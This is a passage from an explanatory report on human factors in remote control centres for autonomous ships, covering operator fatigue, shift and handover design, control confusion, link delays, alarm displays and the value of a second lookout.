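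However, the work has to continue at night, and the Spanish traffic operators became much sleepier on night shifts even though they lived on shore. Sleeping at home doesn't guarantee enough sleep. Operators who usually slept less than eight hours worked 19 of the 32 shifts. Sleepiness rose by an average of 1.1 points in those shifts and 0.15 in the others, though the difference narrowly missed significance (t = 1.91, p = 0.07). Someone who comes home at eight in the morning also has to sleep through daylight and daytime noise.

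Shore work adds its own strains. An operator with several ships may go from one emergency to an unrelated one without time to recover. Operators also lose the sound and movement of the ship, which can alert an officer on the bridge to a change. Shore work probably reduces the fatigue that builds up over weeks at sea, but there is little reason to expect it to remove sleepiness at four in the morning or boredom on a quiet night.

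### Shifts, breaks and other remedies

The MASS Code leaves most of these matters to flag states and companies. In the Code's manning chapter, IMO asks for staffing levels that account for fatigue and give remote operators enough rest, and for watch duties that maintain "operational attentiveness", but sets no maximum shift length. Flag states may apply the STCW watchkeeping standards to control centres, but these require only 77 hours of rest in any seven days, which allows 91 hours of work. According to a document from the Council of the EU, IMO has left the labour and social issues of remote operators to the International Labour Organization. The Nautical Institute's *Fatigue Study commenced by IMO* (2026) reports that in February 2026 IMO began a one-year review of its provisions on seafarers' fatigue and working hours.

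Shorter spells at the desk are the obvious remedy for declining attention, but they require more handovers. A desk changes hands three times a day with eight-hour shifts and 12 times with two-hour spells. If each new operator needs ten minutes to build a full picture of the traffic, someone is catching up for two hours a day instead of half an hour. The two operators could overlap for those ten minutes, although this takes extra staff time, and they should avoid changing over while an encounter is developing. Tired officers gave poorer handovers in Project Horizon, which is another reason for overlap at night.

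Rotation has a similar drawback, because a relief operator who gave each of four colleagues a 15-minute break every hour would have to understand four different traffic pictures an hour. If operators alternated between watching ships and planning voyages, they could spend longer on each task before switching.

MUNIN, the research project behind the figure of six ships per operator, proposed a chain of centres around the world, each supervising ships only during its own daylight hours. According to Arholm, ships would pass from centre to centre as the day went on. This would suit operators' body clocks better than any roster could, but it would require at least two or three transfers of control a day. Under the MASS Code, each centre would also need its own certificate for every ship it operated.

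Extra tasks can relieve boredom, but they need to concern the traffic, since unrelated tasks reduced situation awareness in the experiment by Müller-Plath and colleagues. Predicting which ship the system will give way to next might be a better task. A centre could also insert a simulated encounter with a bad plan into each shift. In the example with one real bad plan in ten shifts, operators would then practise ten times for every real case. But an operator might mistake a real encounter for a drill, or be busy with a drill when a real encounter begins.

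The most radical remedy is to stop continuous monitoring and let operators rest or do other work until an alert sounds. This removes most of the monotony, but nobody is then looking for what the software has missed. Operators who sleep on call may also have sleep inertia, the mental impairment just after waking, when they have to act. EASA, the European aviation regulator, treats it as a potential hazard when a resting pilot has to take over, and the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) advises seafarers to leave 30 minutes between a nap and going back on duty. In the tanker example, the alert came 15 minutes before the collision, so an operator woken by it would still be impaired while dealing with the tanker. Naps during a night shift can work only if someone else is at the desk.

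Managers could try to check whether operators are fit for duty before each shift. But Marsman (2025) concludes from research on air traffic controllers that self-ratings alone may not measure fatigue fully, and that objective measures are hard for control centres to use themselves. The three-minute test that Drogoul and colleagues used is short enough for this, but a centre would need to know which score is too low for supervising ships, and a button-pressing test doesn't measure judgement.

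Centres can also plan around the worst hours. Project Horizon's researchers warn that risk is particularly high when night watches follow lost sleep and the ship passes through narrow or crowded waters. A centre knows its ships' routes in advance, so it could slow a ship so that it reaches a busy strait after sunrise, or put a second operator on duty for the passage. Giving each operator fewer ships between 03:00 and 05:00 would leave more time for a difficult encounter, but it would also leave operators with even less to do on a quiet night.

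## How the control centre's layout, staffing and links add to the difficulty

A second operator on duty for a busy strait helps only if both people know who decides, can see the traffic they are discussing, and have a working connection to the ship. A company settles most of this when it designs the centre, by dividing the work among people, choosing what each workstation shows and controls, and deciding what the link to the ship carries. A poor choice on any of these can delay the operator by minutes when there are only a few in which to act.

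### Who deals with an alert

Most centres now give each operator one vessel, according to Christensen and colleagues. A company with a larger fleet can give each operator more ships, or have operators monitor several ships and pass the hard cases to a specialist.

The six-target alert from the earlier time budget can be used to compare how long each arrangement takes. An operator with one ship has been following its traffic and doesn't need the minute for finding the targets. An operator with several ships was attending to a different one when the alert came and needs the full time. For the arrangement with a specialist, suppose the monitoring operator finds the six targets, then spends 30 seconds reaching the specialist through a supervisor and 60 seconds explaining the situation. The specialist then judges the plan and decides. The last column gives the distance from the tanker after a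 40-degree turn.

| Arrangement | Handovers before the turn | Who has to build a new picture | Time to the new course | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator per ship | 1 | Nobody, if the operator has paid attention | 3 min 55 s | 1.07 miles |
| One operator, several ships | 1, or 2 if a backup takes the other ships | The operator and any backup | 4 min 55 s | 0.98 miles |
| Monitoring operator and specialist | 2 | The operator and the specialist | 6 min 25 s | 0.83 miles |

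The specialist must also hand the ship back afterwards. Meanwhile, somebody has to watch the monitoring operator's other ships. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) describes a visit to a centre where a backup operator takes over the fleet when a critical event occupies the usual operator. Participants thought this arrangement could be fragile with more ships. The backup has to learn the situation of several ships at once, and under the earlier assumptions there is a 41% chance that another of six ships needs help at that moment.

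The best argument for a specialist is that they would get more practice with bad plans. In the earlier example, an operator met a bad plan about once in ten shifts. A specialist who took the hard cases of ten such operators would meet about one per shift. But operators can pass on only the plans they doubt, so the specialist would not see a bad plan that the monitoring operator found convincing. In the fjord experiment, the students who misjudged a situation didn't know they had.

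Man and Persson also heard of a plan for two navigators and an engineer to supervise four to six ferries together. This could spare the navigators some engine and battery alarms, and one navigator could help the other without a formal transfer. The navigators would still need to agree who is responsible for which ship, or each might assume the other is dealing with an alert.

### What went wrong in the MUNIN trials

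Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, tested the arrangement with a specialist as part of MUNIN, the project that proposed six ships per operator. Four master mariners and a ship engineer worked through five scenarios in a prototype control centre over two days. They had 3 to 18 years' experience at sea and received about three hours of briefing and practice. The mariners took turns as operator and captain.

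The operator watched six dashboards, one per ship, each with nine panels that showed a green, yellow or red flag. Yellow meant that something needed attention, and red that it needed immediate action. The operator could change a ship's course and speed from the desk, or ask the supervisor to fetch the captain or the engineer. For precise manoeuvres, the operator and captain went to a separate room with a joystick and a projected chart. The captain was supposed to make the final decision.

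In the collision scenario, a target ship did not do what the COLREGs required, and a red flag appeared. The operator thought he could solve the problem himself and admitted afterwards, "I called the captain late". The captain then had to learn the situation from conversation and shared displays while the ships were getting closer. But in an engine failure, the operator soon asked for the engineer because he knew he lacked the technical knowledge.

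The difference matters for any centre that plans to rely on specialists, because an operator with a navigator's training has good reason to try to solve a traffic problem alone, and the trials had no rule for when to call for help. On the figures above, if the operator spends two minutes judging the plan alone before calling, the distance from the tanker falls from 0.83 to about 0.64 miles. A centre could avoid that delay by requiring a call whenever two or more vessels limit the ship's manoeuvre, but this would also bring in the captain for many encounters that the operator could have handled.

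Alarms were the other main weakness. Some failed to appear, and others came late because the designers had set the thresholds badly. One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks and focused on one part of the display. Participants wanted audible alarms, and camera images and engine noise to check them against. Man and colleagues concluded that a threshold suitable for a ship's bridge may trigger an alarm too late for a shore team, which needs longer to understand the situation. They also recommended that alarms show how a situation is developing, since a colour shows only its current state. They attributed the remaining problems to the loss of direct contact with the ship, passive monitoring, and habits from the bridge that did not fit the new work.

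These trials are good evidence of how such a centre can fail, but weak evidence of how often it would. The researchers interviewed five people and watched them work, but did not compare the arrangement with another. Parts of the software were unfinished and sometimes malfunctioned. A project member played the supervisor to keep the scenarios to plan, so a real supervisor with several calls to deal with could well be slower. The only collision scenario involved one offending ship, and a crowded encounter would have given the captain more to catch up on.

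### Losing ship sense

A mariner's "ship sense" comes from the vessel's motion and sound, the view outside and experience of how the vessel responds. An officer on the bridge feels the ship roll more heavily in a turn and hears the engines change. Man and Persson interviewed or observed 44 maritime professionals, mostly in Nordic short-sea ferry operations. Engineers among them described noticing faults from odd sounds and smells before any alarm threshold was reached. Operators on shore must work these things out from sensor readings.

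The view outside is probably the greatest loss for judging traffic. An officer on the bridge can look from one ship to another in a second and see whether each one's bearing is changing, but a camera may not show both ships at once. In the encounter with A and B, the ships lie 45 degrees to either side of the bow, and the fishing boats lie at 40 degrees. A forward camera that covers 60 degrees reaches only 30 degrees to each side, so it shows none of them. The operator can turn the camera, but then has to remember one ship while looking at the other.

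A wider picture shows each ship in less detail unless pixels are added. If 1,920 pixels cover 60 degrees, a 100-metre ship seen from the side at four miles is about 25 pixels wide. If the same pixels cover 225 degrees, it is about seven pixels wide. Keeping the detail takes more cameras and more of the link's capacity.

*Situation awareness by design*, from Ocean Autonomy Cluster, describes a wide-view control station that Gusev, Tufte and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) presented in 2025. Over seven rounds of design, they went from a single screen in a van to a cockpit with a 225-degree panorama, sound that comes from the direction of its source, and controls that give physical feedback. If the panorama is centred on the bow, it ends exactly where the overtaking sector of Rule 13 begins, so an overtaking ship would appear only on another display.

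The team tested the station with the small ferry milliAmpere1. Ocean Autonomy Cluster reports substantially better situation awareness and lower mental load, but gives no sample size or measurements. The gains seem plausible for someone steering one ferry, but they do not show that an operator could use such a panorama to supervise several ships, each with its own view.

Christensen and colleagues used this control station for the five handover sessions mentioned earlier, in which the hazard was a diver's flag. Operators had to divide their attention between the camera view and the map. They asked for the camera view to show the hazard's name, distance and bearing, along with the ship's path. They also wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard, and preferred a few words to a dense explanation. The researchers recommend putting critical information in the camera view and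 keeping the map for context.

Moving important labels into the camera view may suit a harbour ferry better than a fleet. In the study by Høstmark and colleagues, navigators watching three cargo ships mostly looked at maps, which can show vessels on all sides and several supervised ships at once. An operator looking at the map could more easily miss labels that had been moved to the camera view.

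Adding displays for everything can also make the work harder. One centre that Man and Persson visited had up to 13 screens at a workstation, with different operating rules for navigation, power, alarms, cameras and communication. Participants worried about "carryover", or mistakenly applying what is true of one ship to another. For instance, an operator who has confirmed that a ferry will give way to one supervised ship may assume that a similar ferry will give way to another. This mistake is probably easier to make when the ships and their screens look alike.

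### When people lose track of who has control

A workstation must also show whether it controls the ship. The collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain shows how dangerous confusion over control can be, although it is only an analogy because the ship had a full crew and no shore centre was involved. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in a busy lane of the Singapore Strait. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the commanding officer had the crew move control of the engines to a second console so that the helmsman could concentrate on steering, but the crew unintentionally moved the steering as well.

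The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although the rudder still worked from the other console. The crew at first slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which added to an unintended turn to port. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the destroyer collided with the tanker, and ten sailors died.

The investigators found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. They also pointed to a steering mode that let one console take control from another unilaterally. The safety issues they listed included the watchstanders' fatigue and the decision to transfer control in a congested waterway.

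A ship's crew can often postpone such a handover until traffic thins. A control centre has less choice, because dense traffic is often the reason for the handover. Control may move from the ship's software to the operator's desk, then to a joystick in another room, and perhaps to a crew on board. In Man and Persson's study, participants described a grey zone between the decisions of crews and control centres. Some navigators wanted people on board to keep control of manoeuvring, while an engineer at a control centre wanted the centre to have it from the start. Crews also reported that modes changed automatically during critical approaches, without an alarm.

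The operators in Christensen and colleagues' study wanted the display to show at all times who was in control, and the researchers recommend a clear banner at each change. A centre could also require the person receiving control to confirm it aloud and do a small steering test. This would take a few seconds, far less than the three minutes the destroyer's crew spent trying to regain control.

### Delayed pictures and lost links

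Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that a delay of more than about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres, though this is their opinion and not a measured limit. At 12 knots, a ship moves about six metres in a second, which is negligible when a tanker is miles away but not when a ferry is approaching its dock. A delay also makes steering by joystick harder, because the operator may correct a turn that the ship has already corrected.

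Unequal delays also cause problems when there are several targets. Suppose the camera picture arrives almost at once but the radar tracks are five seconds old. A ship crossing at 12 knots four miles away has moved about 30 metres, or a quarter of a degree in the picture, so its radar label still appears in the right place. A speedboat crossing at 30 knots only 500 metres away has moved 77 metres, or nearly nine degrees, so its label may now sit on empty water or on another boat. The error is greatest for close, fast craft, for which the operator most needs the picture and the tracks to agree.

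Links can also fail completely, as one did while Man and Persson were visiting a control centre. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, suggests running a copy of the ship's control software on shore, which would keep the operator's picture moving during a short interruption.

The copy receives no new sensor data in that time, so it can only project the other vessels' movements from their last known course and speed. Suppose each target has a 10% chance of changing course or speed during a two-minute interruption. If the changes are independent, the copy has a 90% chance of being right about any one target, but only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of being right about all six. The real ship may also turn in response to something missing from the copy, so the display could show the operator's own ship in the wrong position. The display would need to mark these positions as predictions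 and show the age of the last real data.

When a lost link returns, the operator has to recheck every target before relying on the traffic picture, so a 30-second interruption can delay the operator by more than 30 seconds. The ship may also have entered a fallback state and slowed down during the interruption, in which case a planned turn the operator was about to approve no longer applies.

Risk studies have paid little attention to communication between the ship and the control centre. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, cite two literature reviews. One found only one hazard analysis method that researchers had applied with explicit attention to this communication, and the other found only two studies that addressed it. Neurohr and colleagues propose a shared database of technical and human hazards in control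 centres, so that analysts need not start from scratch for each new pairing of ship and centre.

### Alarms with a countdown

Porathe has proposed an alarm display for operators who have not been following a ship because they were resting or busy with another vessel. When an alarm sounds, a large screen shows only what the operator needs for that case. In his example, an icon shows a ship on the port bow that should give way, and an orange border means the operator need not act. The screen also shows the weather, a short analysis by the software and the planned manoeuvre, with a countdown to when the ship will carry it out.

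The operator can choose an alternative with a click and can also correct the software's assumption about another vessel, for example after its officer explains their intentions by radio. This helps in a crowded encounter because a wrong assumption about one vessel can spoil the plan for avoiding all of them. Porathe considers it safer for operators who seldom steer to order a course and speed or move points on the route than to steer fully by hand, although he would keep a joystick for emergencies.

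His main rule for handovers is that the software should never pass the ship to an unprepared operator. It must have a manoeuvre ready in case nobody answers or the link is down. He illustrates the danger of a badly chosen automatic action with the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway in 2019. By his reconstruction, the engines shut down automatically because lubricating oil was low, the crew had no chance to postpone the shutdown, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground. That morning the crew had acknowledged 18 oil alarms, each of which cleared within seconds.

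Porathe also wants centres to assign operators a readiness level, which sets how long an operator may take to respond. The level would vary over a shift, with operators supervising fewer ships in difficult waters and more on the open ocean. The ship's software could use this response time to decide how early to raise an alarm. This would address a weakness of fixed alarm times, but the level would have to reflect what the operator is doing now, because an operator who is busy with another ship for the next four minutes cannot respond within that time.

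The proposal is a concept that has not been tested in an experiment, and its example covers only one ship's alarm. Suppose two ships, each with six relevant targets, raise alarms at the same time, leaving the operator five minutes to respond to one and six to the other. In the earlier time budget, the operator needs 3 minutes 50 seconds per ship, from selecting it to giving the order. If the operator handles the more urgent ship first, the order to the second comes after 7 minutes 40 seconds. That is 1 minute 40 seconds too late, and the second ship has already started its manoeuvre.

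Dealing first with the ship that has the shortest countdown may also be the wrong choice. If that ship has plenty of room for its planned turn and a second ship has only poor options, the operator should probably let the first ship carry out its plan and study the second. This works only if the first ship doesn't wait for approval before turning.

A combined alarm display could therefore rank ships by how much a person's judgement is likely to help, taking into account the time left, the safety margin of the plan and what happens if nobody responds. The ranking would be wrong if the software overlooked a boat and so overestimated the margin. The display would also need to group alarms with a common cause, such as fog or a failed link. Engineers on one hybrid ferry told Man and Persson that nearly half of its alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors, and engineers on another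 described blackouts that set off hundreds of alarms at once. Even an excellent collision display would be of little use if operators had to find it among so many other alarms.

### What a lookout adds

Ronca, Uflaz and colleagues (2023) tested the value of a second person on a crewed ship, which again is only an analogy for a control centre. In *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System*, they recreated a 2008 Dover Strait collision in which neither ship had a lookout on the bridge. In a full-size bridge simulator, 13 officers faced the situation alone and 13 others had a lookout who reported every target.

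The officers with a lookout reacted 22.5% faster. They also scored 74.6% higher on a performance index, but this index gives equal weight to avoiding collisions and making few radio calls. Calling another ship can be a sensible way to resolve an encounter, so good seamanship may lower the score. The reported 61.5% reduction in collision probability is easier to interpret. With 13 people in each group, it is consistent with eight fewer collisions, which is a large difference.

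The evidence on workload is mixed. Brain recordings indicated less workload and stress and more attention with the lookout, but the officers' own NASA-TLX ratings showed no significant difference (p = 0.52). The groups consisted of different people, and the researchers had excluded eight others because of technical problems. The benefit in ordinary service is probably smaller, because the researchers chose an accident in which a missing lookout had played a part and used the same experienced, attentive lookout every time.

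Still, the experiment suggests that an operator working alone in dense traffic lacks a lookout's help as well as spare time. The lookout found targets while the officer kept control, so nobody had to hand over the ship or explain the whole encounter to someone new. In MUNIN's arrangement, the person who came to help was a captain, who had to understand the whole situation before deciding. A control centre could instead send a second person to the operator's desk and leave the decision with the operator. If that person halved the time needed to find six targets, the operator in the earlier time budget would finish 15 seconds early instead of 15 seconds late.

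A ship's lookout can see things through the window that the radar may have missed. A colleague on shore who reads the same chart as the operator can miss the same things, and their agreement can add false confidence. To do a lookout's job, the colleague would have to watch the unprocessed camera and radar pictures for vessels the system isn't tracking, and the pictures would have to reach the centre in enough detail to show a small boat.
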